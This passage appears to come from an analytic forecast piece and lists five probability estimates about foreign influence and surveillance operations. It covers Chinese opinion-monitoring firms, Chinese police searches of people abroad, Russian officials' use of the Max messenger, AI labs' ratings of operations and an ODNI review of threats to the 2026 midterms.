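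1. **60 percent:** A leak, indictment, sanctions notice or threat report names a Chinese opinion-monitoring company other than GoLaxy as the operator of fake accounts on a foreign platform. The industry has many vendors, and OpenAI has already described a probable government contractor without naming it.
2. **30 percent:** A published document or court filing shows Chinese police searching a police or identity database for a particular person living abroad. They have every reason to do this, but such searches leave few traces outside China.
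3. **20 percent:** Investigators document Russian officials using data from the messenger Max against a particular person who lives outside Russia. Max has the contacts and family links that officials would need. The probability is low because an outsider would have to prove that the information came from Max and not from an informant or a hacked phone.
4. **10 percent:** Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta rates an operation by a Chinese police unit or opinion-monitoring company Category 4 or higher on the Breakout Scale. Better writing alone should not be enough, since these operators have mostly lacked an audience.
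5. **35 percent:** ODNI publishes an unclassified review of foreign threats to the 2026 midterms. At the pace of the 2022 review it would just meet the deadline, but the 2024 review suggests a longer wait.
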